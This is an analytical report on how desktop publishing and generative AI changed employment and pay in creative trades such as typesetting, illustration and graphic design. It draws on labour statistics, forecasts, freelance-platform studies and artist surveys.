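A full standard deviation is far more than most occupations changed in a decade. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation between occupations in wage growth and little more than 2 per cent in employment growth. The relationship is real, but it is of very little use for predicting what will happen to any one trade.

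The word measure also treats old-fashioned words as expert. "Mop" scored as fairly specialised before a correction based on words that American nine-year-olds know. Managers score too low because their job descriptions are vague. Printing descriptions from 1977 are full of old craft terms, so the method might overstate how much expertise those trades required.

### Two clerks and a proofreader

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks are the main example. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. The figures below are from Autor and Thompson, with pay adjusted for inflation.

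| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Change | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, leaving clerks to work out why two sets of figures disagreed. Inventory clerks were left with counting and shelving after scanners and stock systems took over pricing and record-keeping, which had required training.

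Other causes probably contributed to this contrast. By the same study's figures, average pay rose by about a quarter over the period, so accounting clerks gained only about a tenth relative to other workers. In the model, an occupation that becomes more expert loses jobs only relative to others, so an absolute loss of 32 per cent needs a further explanation, such as employers having all the bookkeeping they wanted. Online shopping, which needed huge warehouses, contributed to the growth in inventory clerks. But higher demand would normally have raised their pay, so the fall in pay is good evidence that the job had also become easier to enter.

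Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that proofreading is an inexpert task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant. A spelling checker therefore saves the professor a chore but makes part of the assistant's skill redundant.

Proofreaders mostly lost simple tasks. The 1977 description of the job included placing the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, a task that scores more than six standard deviations below the average occupation. The remaining tasks were harder, and wages rose while the number of jobs fell. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, Autor said that proofreading used to mean spell-checking and is now about "helping people write".

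On this account, there are fewer proofreaders because fewer people are qualified. But writers with spelling checkers may also have stopped sending their text to proofreaders, just as designers stopped sending work to typesetters. Rising pay seems to favour the first explanation, since a loss of orders should push pay down. But it doesn't settle the question, because average pay also rises when the least skilled leave, even if nobody who stays gets a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate actual raises from this change in who remains, across all occupations, but their data weren't precise enough.

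### Why typesetters didn't become inventory clerks

In typesetting, computers removed the expert tasks that compositors had spent years learning. The model predicts that this would lower pay and increase the number of jobs. The prediction about pay holds at least for prepress workers as a whole, who have lost the pay premium they once had, but the number of jobs fell sharply instead of rising.

Unlike typesetters, taxi drivers were still needed after software replaced one of their skills, because passengers needed someone to drive the car. Neil Thompson said in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* that satellite navigation had made drivers' knowledge of the streets redundant. According to Stanford HAI, the number of taxi drivers rose by 249 per cent between 2000 and 2020, while their wages stagnated. Ride-hailing apps must have caused much of that growth.

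After 1985 designers could set type themselves. As the model predicts, many more people could now do the job, and many more did. They worked as designers, editors and secretaries, so statisticians didn't count them as typesetters. The model describes what happened to typesetting as a task, but it fails for typesetters because the remaining work moved to other occupations.

Drafters fit the model better. CAD removed tracing and lettering, which were junior tasks, and the occupation shrank while its pay stayed well above the median. Graphic designers fit the separate finding about the number of tasks, because they took on typesetting and file preparation and their numbers grew.

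The study's treatment of extreme cases also limits its use here, because occupations that collapsed are the first ones to examine when asking which occupations vanish. In one test, Autor and Thompson predicted each occupation's change in expertise from the routine tasks it had in 1977. This prediction is significantly related to employment only when they leave out four occupations that collapsed, including telephone operators and office machine operators. The test also excludes typists and bank tellers, because all their tasks counted as routine and the method needs some non-routine ones. The broader link between expertise and employment holds with the four collapsed occupations included.

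### Hand-offs and briefs

A hand-off is a piece of work that one person sends to a specialist with instructions and gets back finished. Typesetting, photo retouching and drafting were all hand-offs. The customer here is whoever placed the order, such as a designer or an architect, and not necessarily the client who paid for the advertisement or the building.

Work that customers handed to a specialist was vulnerable when they could do a passable job themselves with the software and explaining the work took longer than doing it. Customers also handed off illustration and difficult retouching, but few could do either well enough themselves.

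This predictor does not explain the job losses among typesetters in the 1970s or retouchers at Sun Printers, because their customers had not taken over the work. In both cases, machines made the remaining specialists much faster, as would be expected if the work was routine.

Film strippers are a mixed case, because customers took over part of their work and the rest disappeared along with film.

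A related feature was whether the worker had the client's brief, which explained what the work was for. When software combined several jobs into one, the person who already knew what the client wanted was the natural choice to do it. A designer who knew why the client wanted a larger headline could change it, check whether the page still worked, and alter the picture to match. A typesetter who received only the text and a type size couldn't have made those decisions, even with the same program.

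The best evidence that software skill didn't protect workers from displacement is that desktop publishing specialists knew the software as well as designers did and still lost the work. The comparison isn't perfect, because designers also had more education and did other kinds of work.

Taking the brief directly from the client protects a worker from being displaced by other people in the production chain, but not if the client no longer needs that chain. Bank tellers dealt with customers all day, and their numbers fell steeply once customers could bank on their phones.

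### Demand and responsibility

Demand elasticity has the strongest theoretical case of the predictors but the least evidence, because nobody seems to have measured it for any of the six trades. Elasticity can't explain the growth in the number of designers if that growth is the only evidence that demand for design was elastic.

Demand can have a large effect on employment. In 2008, official forecasters expected the number of people who move stock and freight by hand to fall slightly. By 2018, it had risen by 27.5 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics links this growth to online shopping, which a forecast based only on warehouse robots would have missed.

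Legal responsibility hardly varied among the six trades, so comparing them can't show whether it predicted displacement. Drafters come closest to having such responsibility, because a mistake in their work can bring down a building. But in the United States, a licensed architect or engineer normally signs the drawings and is legally responsible for them.

Requiring someone to sign for each drawing may even have hurt drafters. The signer has to check any drawing a drafter prepares, and as drawing gets faster, checking uses up more of the time that delegating saves. Responsibility for the drawing would then protect the signer's job but not the drafter's.

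The number of architects grew, but they also controlled the brief and had degrees, so legal responsibility may not explain the growth. Radiologists also carry heavy legal responsibility, and their number rose by 30 per cent between 2000 and 2019, according to figures quoted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the number of all doctors in patient care rose by 34 per cent, so growing demand for medical care is enough to explain the rise in radiologists.

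### The six trades compared

The table scores each trade on the work it did just before its main software arrived. The scores are judgements based on the job definitions and histories in the earlier sections.

| Trade | Mostly routine? | Could customers do it themselves? | Held the brief? | Elastic demand? | Expert tasks removed? | Answerable for the result? | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
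| Typesetters | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Vanished |
| Film strippers | Mostly | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes | For a printable page | Vanished with film, but never counted separately |
| Retouchers | No | Yes, except difficult pictures | Rarely | Unclear | Hand skills yes, judgement no | No | Hand trade almost gone; digital specialists uncounted |
| Drafters | Partly | Increasingly | No | Unclear | Mostly not | Partly, but others signed | Shrank |
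| Illustrators | No | Rarely, though they could buy stock | Partly | Unclear | Mostly not | No | Payroll jobs held; freelancers poorly counted |
| Graphic designers | No | Sometimes | Usually | Perhaps | No | To the client | Grew |

If a partial match counts as half, routine content correctly predicts the outcome for four and a half of the six trades. It is wrong for retouchers and half right for drafters. The hand-off rule and holding the brief each score five and a half, with the hand-off rule losing half a point on film strippers and holding the brief losing half a point on illustrators, the doubtful case. These two features are too closely related to tell apart using only six trades.

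In Autor and Thompson's model, losing expert tasks should increase employment. Only drafters clearly fit this prediction, because they kept most of their expert work but lost more than half their jobs. In Braverman's account of the decline of craft, losing expert tasks should destroy jobs. That prediction scores four and a half, the same as routine content, but it doesn't account for the drafters' job losses.

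The simple rule predicted displacement better than routine content did, but by only one point. Most of that lead comes from retouchers, the trade with the worst employment data. If more people now work as digital retouchers than ever worked with an airbrush, the prediction from routine content was correct for that trade.

Routine content and the hand-off rule predict displacement better together than separately. Routine content helps predict how many hours of work software will save, and the hand-off rule helps predict who will do the remaining hours. Typesetters were vulnerable on both counts, and they lost jobs in two separate waves.

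### Frey and Osborne's scores

Frey and Osborne (2013) used traits such as originality, persuasion and dexterity to estimate the probability that computers could take over each American occupation. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) reproduces their main result, that 47 per cent of jobs were at high risk, 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk.

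Low-risk occupations scored much higher for originality than high-risk ones, averaging 51 against 32. For fine arts, the averages were 12 and 1.3. Finger dexterity scores hardly differed. A method like this rates illustrators and designers as safer, and their jobs did hold up. But it would probably also have rated a retoucher who could repaint a hand convincingly as safer. It doesn't account for whether customers could take over the work themselves or buy a picture that somebody else had already drawn.

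The scores also came too late to forecast what would happen to most of these trades. By 2013, nearly all the typesetting firms had been closed for almost twenty years.

As a forecast for the whole workforce, Frey and Osborne's figure of 47 per cent would have required jobs to disappear much faster than in the past. A 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics review found that occupations shrinking by at least a quarter per decade between 1999 and 2018 had held only 9 per cent of jobs at the start. Even if a list covering 47 per cent of jobs had included all of those occupations, about four fifths of the jobs on it would have been in occupations that didn't shrink that fast. But Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do, and employers don't always use the machines that exist.

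The Bureau of Labor Statistics also examined 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had named as vulnerable. Older computers had little effect on ten of them, and jobs in those ten grew by 13.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018, twice as fast as jobs overall. The number of interpreters and translators grew by half. Jobs in the other 17, which older software had already affected, grew by only 2.7 per cent. The data stop before generative AI, so they show only how accurate the warnings were up to then.

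The bureau's forecasters weren't especially accurate about single occupations either. They expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3 per cent in that decade, but it fell by 41 per cent.

Another ranking based on tasks had similar trouble telling occupations apart. In 2018 researchers scored occupations by how well their tasks suited machine learning, and the slides in Autor and Thompson reproduce the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Mechanical drafters came near the top, alongside concierges and funeral directors. All three may well have tasks that suit machine learning, but they seem unlikely to face the same prospects.

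### Trying the rule on other occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 30 occupations with especially large job losses between 1999 and 2018. Prepress workers lost 73 per cent of their jobs, photographic process workers 78 per cent, and typists and word processors 80 per cent.

Typists fit the hand-off rule very well, because managers began to type their own letters. Switchboard operators and file clerks fit it reasonably well too. But about a dozen of the 30 were jobs such as operating a sewing machine or a lathe, and customers did not take over that work. Factory machinery and foreign competition better explain those cases. The rule seems to apply mainly to people who support other workers in an office or studio.

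Occupations that prepared work for others did not always shrink when the recipients could do that work with the same software. Paralegal jobs grew by 14 per cent between 2008 and 2018, although lawyers could search documents with the software paralegals used. A lawyer's hour costs far more than a paralegal's, so delegating is worthwhile even when the lawyer could do the work just as quickly. An occupation can also gain work from related ones, and forecasters expected paralegals to take over tasks from legal secretaries and junior lawyers.

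A list of the occupations that declined most also can't show how often the rule wrongly predicts displacement. Measuring that would require scoring the occupations that survived as well.

### How much six trades can prove

With six trades and six features, one feature was quite likely to fit the outcomes by luck. If a coin toss decided each feature's score for every trade, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that at least one feature matched five or more of the six outcomes.

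The features also tend to occur together. Typesetters did routine work, worked without a brief and lost their expert tasks, so their decline supports three explanations equally well. Only the cases of retouchers and drafters help much to distinguish the effect of work being routine from the effect of customers being able to take it over.

The hand-off rule also benefits from hindsight, because it is easy to say now that designers could do a typesetter's work. People at the time were sometimes right about such things, as the Office of Technology Assessment was about engineers and drawing. But others doubted that designers would ever correct colour at their desks, or expected desktop publishing to keep growing as a separate job, and the rule would have predicted less accurately if they had filled in the table.

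Some of the losses had other causes. Print declined, digital cameras replaced film, and firms sent drafting and retouching abroad. The outcome column doesn't distinguish trades that lost work for these reasons from trades whose customers began doing the work themselves, so the rule looks more accurate than it is.

For a fairer test, researchers could have readers score several hundred occupations for hand-offs, using the official job definitions of 1977 and without knowing what happened to each occupation. They could then compare the scores with later employment. Scoring routine content from the same definitions would let them check whether the hand-off rule still predicts displacement better than routine content does.

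## What generative AI has done to creative work so far

Generative AI has reduced the number of image and writing jobs that clients post on freelance sites, and many people who do this work report falling prices or less security. The effect on salaried jobs is less clear. The number of graphic designers on American payrolls fell by 7.7 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but other kinds of designers lost jobs almost as fast, including some whose work is mostly physical. Official forecasters expect only small changes by 2035.

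### What the tools do

By late 2026, image models could produce a finished picture from a written description, and video models could produce short clips the same way. Ordinary design software includes similar functions. Photoshop can extend a photograph beyond its edges or fill a gap in it, and Canva, a website for making layouts from templates, can generate images for those layouts.

Workers disagree about how good the results are. In Hasan's *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a Bangladeshi designer said in mid-2025 that AI could make in 15 minutes a logo that used to take three to five days. An illustrator surveyed for Jiang, Taylor and Agnew's *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) had tried the tools for still pictures and short animations and never got a usable result.

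Research on the effects lags well behind the tools. The best-known studies of freelancers measure what happened after the first popular image generators appeared in 2022, and those generators were much weaker than today's.

### Freelance sites after 2022

Changes in demand show up early on freelance sites because many jobs there last only a few days. A client who switches to AI stops posting, while an employer has to dismiss a staff designer or wait for them to leave.

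Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job posts on a leading site. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual work. Hasan reports that posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived.

A count of job posts shows what clients stopped ordering, but not where the work went. Some clients presumably made the pictures themselves, and others may have asked a freelancer they already knew. If most of the missing jobs were small, paid hours fell by less than 17 per cent.

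*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, looks at individual freelancers instead. After ChatGPT's release, those in affected occupations who still found work had 4.7 per cent fewer jobs and earned 5.1 per cent less a month. The two falls are almost equal, so average pay per job can hardly have changed, and these freelancers lost income mainly because they got fewer jobs. The figures leave out people who found no work at all, who lost the most. The researchers also repeated the analysis for the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney and found similar losses among freelancers in design, image editing and art.

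Another early study had a different result. In 2023, Jing Liu and colleagues found a drop in the text and coding jobs that clients posted on the freelance site Upwork, but no similar drop in image work. They thought image generators were still too narrow in scope to have much effect.

Liu's and Hui's results could both be right. If clients post as many image jobs as before but more freelancers compete for them, each freelancer gets less work. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Demirci and her co-authors also counted posts and found a decline.

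*From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research finding that experienced, top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to generative AI lost at least as much as other freelancers. This may be because clients pay more for proven freelancers partly to avoid bad work, and they have less reason to do so if AI makes a beginner's work passable.

Ole Teutloff and colleagues studied which freelance skills gained and lost demand. On online labour markets, demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent, according to *AI and jobs*, a review of the research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). Demand for work on AI itself rose. Clients wanted fewer novices, even in roles where AI assists people rather than replacing them.

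Some freelancers responded to generative AI by applying for a wider range of jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found freelancers looking for new niches after the technology arrived. Moving to a new niche helps the freelancer who moves, but it also increases competition there.

A February 2026 study of company spending by the payments company Ramp found that more than half of the businesses that had paid for freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025, according to the careers site New Bearings. Freelance platforms' share of company budgets fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the share spent on AI models rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. Graphic design was among the categories that lost most.

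The first of those figures probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because some companies that hired freelancers in 2022 would have stopped by 2025 anyway. Ramp also estimated that companies spent only 3 cents on AI for every dollar they saved on freelancers. At that rate, replacing freelancers accounts for less than 1 per cent of the new spending on AI. Still, a fall of almost four fifths in freelance spending is much larger than the early studies would suggest. Better models could explain part of the difference, as could companies that kept using freelancers but hired them directly.

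### Graphic designers on American payrolls

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey counted 212,720 graphic designers in 2023. The number rose slightly in 2024, then fell to 197,830 in May 2025, according to figures the software company Adobe compiled from the same survey.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size, since the standard error of the 2023 count was only 0.7 per cent. But the same survey showed the number of animators rising 76 per cent in a single year, so one year's change needs to be confirmed by the next year's data.

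According to *What will the percent change in people employed as designers*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, employment among all designers fell by 6.5 per cent in the same year, and graphic designers made up 36 per cent of the category. If these figures are right, employment among the other designers fell by about 5.8 per cent, not much less than the 7.7 per cent fall among graphic designers.

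About half of all design jobs involve arranging physical spaces. The number of merchandise displayers, who dress shop windows and set out goods, fell by 14 per cent, although image generators can't do that work. Something else, such as weak retail spending or a change in how employers classified their staff, must therefore have reduced demand for at least some designers in 2025. If it affected graphic designers equally, AI could explain only about two percentage points of their 7.7 per cent loss. But graphic designers and merchandise displayers work for different industries, so AI's true share could be much larger or zero.

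American graphic design firms were also shrinking long before generative AI. Voronoi reports that they lost 31 per cent of their jobs between 2000 and January 2025, while total private employment grew by 22 per cent. The first figure covers only specialist design firms, so it excludes a designer who leaves a studio to do the same work in a company's marketing department.

Pay shows no sudden drop. Adobe calculates that the median graphic designer earned 1.2 per cent less in real terms in 2025 than in 2015. Most of that decade came before image generators. Median pay can also stay level while an occupation shrinks, if employers mainly stop hiring beginners. The figure leaves out the self-employed, whose income AI would probably affect first.

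### The official projections for 2035

In early 2026, the official projection in O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends* was still that the number of graphic designers would grow by 2 per cent, from 265,900 in 2024 to 271,500 in 2034. The next edition, published in August 2026, projects a fall of 1.7 per cent between 2025 and 2035.

The table below combines the new projections with changes in pay. The job totals for illustrators and animators come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The projected percentages and the total for art directors come from WageDex's *Art Director Job Outlook*, which republishes the bureau's tables. The pay figures are Adobe's and cover only people on payrolls.

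| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 | Change in real median pay, 2015–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 197,830 (payroll only) | −1.7% | −1.2% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 28,900 | −2.9% | −12.1% |
| Special effects artists and animators | 51,900 | −0.3% | +17.4% |
| Art directors | 140,200 | +4.2% | −5.8% |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | +3.5% | |

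The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a loss of only about 800 jobs in the category that combines fine artists and illustrators, but the outlook is worse for illustrators than for the category as a whole. The Bureau expects private collectors and museums to support demand for some fine artists, and competition from AI-generated pictures to reduce the number of illustrators. If illustrators held a fifth of the category's jobs and accounted for the whole loss, they would lose about 14 per cent of their jobs. Nobody publishes their actual share, so the percentage could be higher or lower.

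The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects almost no change in the number of jobs for animators. It expects video games, films and television to keep up demand, while AI speeds up some tasks and may reduce the number of people needed. The projection starts from a lower base, because the bureau's estimate of current jobs fell 9 per cent, from 57,100 in 2024 to 51,900 in 2025. According to the bureau, 63 per cent of these jobs belong to self-employed people, whose numbers are harder to estimate.

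Art directors are expected to gain jobs. They supervise the people in the other rows of the table, and their work is mostly deciding what a picture or page should do. But the gain is only 5,900 jobs in ten years, and 95 per cent of the projected openings come from people leaving the occupation.

These projections deliberately leave out any dramatic effect of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. The bureau says it has no data on how AI's effect on productivity will differ between industries. It does adjust some projections for AI, but conservatively, where there is convincing evidence of a change. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists arts and design among the few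 groups where most of these adjustments fall.

A forecast of −1.7 per cent therefore comes close to predicting that AI will affect designers about as gradually as earlier software did. Employers were more pessimistic. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of 1,000 employers in 55 countries, graphic design ranked as the 11th fastest-declining job over the next five years, according to Creative Boom's *It's official*. In the previous survey, it had counted as moderately growing. Employers know their own hiring plans, but they may also repeat what they have read about AI, and a ranking doesn't show how many jobs they expect to cut.

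### Are young workers losing out?

Employers can stop hiring beginners in an occupation even while most of its jobs remain. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, with the losses concentrated among young workers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI reduced hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13 per cent.

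Bharat Chandar, who also worked on the payroll study, found no clear gap between more and less exposed occupations in the household survey. In Denmark, researchers found effects smaller than 1 per cent.

The American studies reach different results partly because they measure different groups. If 8 per cent of an occupation's workers are aged 22 to 25, and their number falls by 13 per cent while the number of older workers stays the same, the occupation loses only about 1 per cent of its workers. A loss that small is easy to miss among ordinary yearly changes.

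The household survey is also too small to track the number of young workers in a single occupation. If 8 per cent of graphic designers were that young, a 13 per cent fall in their number would remove only one or two people from a month's sample. Payroll records cover far more workers, but only at companies that use the payroll firm, and those companies may not be typical.

Researchers also disagree about what caused the drop in entry-level hiring. Some attribute it to the wider economy, as Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) note in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. Companies usually cut junior hiring first when business slows, because that is cheaper than dismissing experienced staff. Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI removes the effect of a slowdown only if it affects both groups equally.

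None of these studies is a good test for artists. Researchers usually decide which occupations are exposed by scoring their tasks against what AI can do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five such sets of scores, and warns that most of them cover only language models, not image or video generation. Three of the sets are based on judgements of what AI could do with technology from mid-2023 or earlier. Illustrators could therefore get a low score because ChatGPT was bad at drawing in 2023, and be placed in the comparison group of supposedly unaffected workers. If image models did reduce illustrators' work, that mistake would make the measured gap between the two groups too small.

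### Vacancies

Wang and colleagues studied a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 to see whether employers were hiring for different jobs or changing the existing ones. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and estimate which ones AI could speed up substantially.

From the third quarter of 2023, the average job advertisement contained less work of that kind. A shift in hiring towards less exposed jobs accounted for 52 per cent of the decline, and changes in the tasks within similar jobs accounted for another 39 per cent. The rest came from the two happening together. Both changes mattered for junior jobs, while the shift in hiring accounted for 71 per cent of the decline in senior jobs.

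This finding matters for design because a count of "graphic designers" would not show the second change. A company could advertise the same title as in 2021 but want someone to plan campaigns and check AI-generated pictures rather than draw banners. Job advertisements are an imperfect guide, however, because employers copy old ones and ask for skills they never use.

The timing is also consistent with causes other than AI. Exposure was highest in finance, professional services and information, so a hiring slump in those industries would have lowered the average even without AI. Exposure also partly recovered after 2023, while AI models kept improving.

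Goldman Sachs economists found a similar pattern in job openings, according to the Daily Herald. Openings had fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI could replace workers, and had fallen more gradually elsewhere. Since openings fell in both groups, AI can't be the only cause.

### What 378 artists reported

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026. The artists included illustrators, graphic designers, animators and tattooists.

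- 90 per cent said that AI had reduced their opportunities to earn.
- 75 per cent said it had made their job or their clientele less secure.
- 54 per cent said it had reduced their income, and 43 per cent were neutral.
- 33 per cent said that clients or employers now expected work sooner, and 65 per cent had seen no change.

Comparing the first and third answers suggests that at least a third of the artists saw fewer opportunities but hadn't lost income. Some may have replaced lost clients by working harder to find new ones. Others may have been repeating what colleagues told them about the market, which is less reliable than reporting their own experience.

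Ninety-nine per cent of them disliked generative AI, and 85 per cent never used it in their work. Pressure to use it came mainly from employers, and one animator said the encouragement felt close to compulsory. Freelancers more often had clients who discouraged it because they worried about copyright, quality or reputation. One illustrator said publishers enforced a ban, while advertisers were more relaxed.

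Even artists who refuse to use AI may have to deal with it. Some clients send a generated image as the starting point for a commission, and some artists now record themselves drawing to prove a picture is theirs.

The sample probably exaggerates the harm. Jiang, who is also an illustrator, recruited 343 of the artists through online communities, and the invitation described the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace. The researchers acknowledge that people with strong or negative views were more likely to answer. But artists who had already left the profession had less reason to take part, which would make the losses look smaller. Checking portfolios kept out people who weren't artists, but it couldn't correct either bias.

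### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 and published the results in November 2026. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used AI.

Sixteen of the 30 also said that AI was replacing freelance work, and 13 of those 16 used it themselves. Most thought it threatened other people, such as beginners, those who didn't update their skills, or those who made simple banners and logos.

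Their accounts show how prices can fall even when a client never uses AI, as long as the threat to use it is believable. Israt Jahan, who works in marketing, said that clients offered her less because they could "do this with AI, too". Sajjad Hossain, a former graphic designer, said freelancers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5. By 2025 people were charging $1 to $3. A designer whose price drops from $5 to $2 has to sell two and a half times as many logos to earn the same, which AI makes possible only if there are enough customers.

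Hossain blamed the fall in prices first on inexperienced freelancers, and then on template sites and AI. Cheap competitors and templates both existed before image generators, so AI can't be the only cause. Only three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly. Hasan proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that workers adopt AI to protect themselves and collectively lower the price of their work by doing so.

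Twenty-five of the 30 participants were students, so many probably had little experience of the market before 2022. Hasan also required an active profile on a freelance site and earnings of more than $300, which excluded people who had given up or never got started. These facts help explain why so many participants believed that other people were in danger, rather than themselves.

Neither group is typical of creative workers. The share of designers using AI would be estimated at about 15 per cent from one sample and 91 per cent from the other. But both groups say some clients now expect to pay less or receive more.

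### Rising demand and new jobs

The best evidence of growth is in website and app design. In a Chicago Fed comparison of 19 occupations that Frey and Osborne had scored as low-risk in 2013, employment of web developers and digital interface designers grew by 28.3 per cent, against a group average of 1.9 per cent. According to Adobe, web and digital interface designers earned a median of $104,000 in 2025, 65 per cent more than graphic designers, and their real pay had risen by 17.8 per cent in ten years.

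Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* uses such numbers to argue that design is still growing, but under other job titles. It quotes an official projection of 7 per cent growth for web developers and digital designers between 2024 and 2034. The college sells design courses, so it has a reason to be hopeful. The category also includes programmers, and the totals don't show how many graphic designers have moved into these jobs.

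Some new work consists of repairing what AI produces. Gizmodo mentions former graphic designers who now fix ugly or faulty AI images. One of Hasan's interviewees, a web developer, said that clients often build 60 to 70 per cent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. A graphic designer in the same study has to redo ideas that clients generated with AI. Repairs give experienced people work but create few openings for beginners. Nobody has counted these repair jobs, and they could become rarer as the models improve.

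A few artists have gained customers because they don't use AI. One illustrator and printer in the survey by Jiang and colleagues said the spread of generated pictures had brought in more buyers who cared about handmade things. Many conventions where artists sell their work directly to fans ban AI art. Of the artists surveyed, 17 per cent were positive about the future of their careers, some because they expected demand for human work to last or recover. Customers in this market choose a picture partly for how it was made, but companies that need a banner quickly usually don't.

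## Does the earlier pattern carry over to generative AI?

The earlier pattern carries over better for graphic designers than for illustrators. Designers gained from page-layout software because they knew what the client wanted and could now produce the page themselves. Generative AI similarly lets clients skip the designer or illustrator, at least for a single picture, but whether they will do this for larger jobs is much less certain.

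### The argument from history

People who expect creative work to grow often point to earlier tools. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier software automated execution, such as setting type or cutting a mask.
2. The people who held the brief absorbed that work, and their numbers grew.
3. Generative AI is another tool of the same kind.
4. Therefore the number of designers and illustrators will grow.

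In *Generative AI won't kill graphic design jobs* (Jones, 2023), Adobe executive Ashley Still compared image generators with the camera, which people had wrongly expected to end painting. She said innovations can "bring more people into the medium and increase the need for professionals". A design historian makes a similar case in Adobe Design's *Creativity is human*, recalling that desktop publishing "created greater demand for designers and illustrators". Adobe sells both Photoshop and an image generator, so it has an interest in this view.

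Others reject the comparison. TechSpot's *Just as cameras didn't end painting, generative AI won't kill graphic design* reports Still's remarks but adds that such tools "will cost people work, and in some cases their jobs". A critic in updown.ru's *Can Artists Find a Middle Ground Between Embracing and Rejecting AI?* objects to "a false equivalence that erases the history of labor relations".

Painting survived the camera as an art form, but that is weak evidence about painting as an occupation because it doesn't show how many portrait painters kept their customers.

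Desktop publishing is a better example, and it supports the first two premises fairly well for designers. They took over typesetting and their numbers grew, although that growth had started earlier. But illustrators usually worked to a designer's or editor's brief, and there is no good evidence that drawing software increased their numbers. Even if generative AI were exactly like Photoshop, the argument would support a forecast of more designers but not more illustrators.

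### Who can operate the tool?

A Photoshop user painting an arm still had to know where the muscle should be, whereas an image model can produce the muscle, the light and the brushstrokes from a one-sentence description. The comparison with Photoshop still holds for a retoucher who uses AI to fill a gap in a photograph, because the retoucher picks the gap and judges the result, but not for a café owner who gets a finished poster by typing a description.

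A client such as a café owner, who would once have written a brief for an illustrator, can now give much the same words to a model. Designers were in a similar position in 1985, when setting type themselves became quicker than explaining it to a typesetter. For legal purposes, the US Copyright Office equates writing a prompt with giving instructions to a commissioned artist, according to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works*.

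Generative AI threatens illustrators more than stock pictures did because a generated picture can be much closer to what the client wanted. A stock library is unlikely to have a man pouring a dinosaur out of an oil barrel, but anyone who thinks of that picture can describe it to a model. This weakens the protection that illustrators had when no existing picture would do. Cost alone doesn't explain the greater threat. In the earlier invented example, an $800 commission had to be worth $920 more to the client than a $20 stock picture that took half an hour to find. If a generated picture costs $1 and takes an hour of prompting, the commission must be worth $919 more, which is practically the same.

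Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) describes a creative director who gives a brief to an AI model after the team has brainstormed, and starts again if the model suggests any of the same ideas. This practice would favour illustrators with unusual ideas as long as models keep suggesting obvious ones, though plenty of clients are happy with an obvious idea.

Some agencies still need trained operators. Adobe Design's *You can't describe your way to great design* shows designers using ComfyUI, a program for linking image-processing steps in a diagram, to relight pictures, change their style and combine them. This work takes skill, but desktop publishing also took skill in 1998, and that wasn't enough to save the occupation.

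### Are clients doing the work themselves?

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients hire freelancers to do on Upwork. It sorts more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how much each category's share of Upwork posts changed from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

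| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts | Relative change in Upwork share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.45% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 5.91% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.30% | 10.47% | −1% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 0.14% | 1.34% | +3% |
| Video and animation | 1.02% | 9.98% | +16% |

Clients seem to be doing their own writing, and illustration looks more like writing than like graphic design. Between 2023 and 2025, 43 of 63 categories lost share on Upwork if they were relatively common in ChatGPT use and gained share if they were relatively uncommon. The other 20 did the opposite, so substitution is only part of the explanation.

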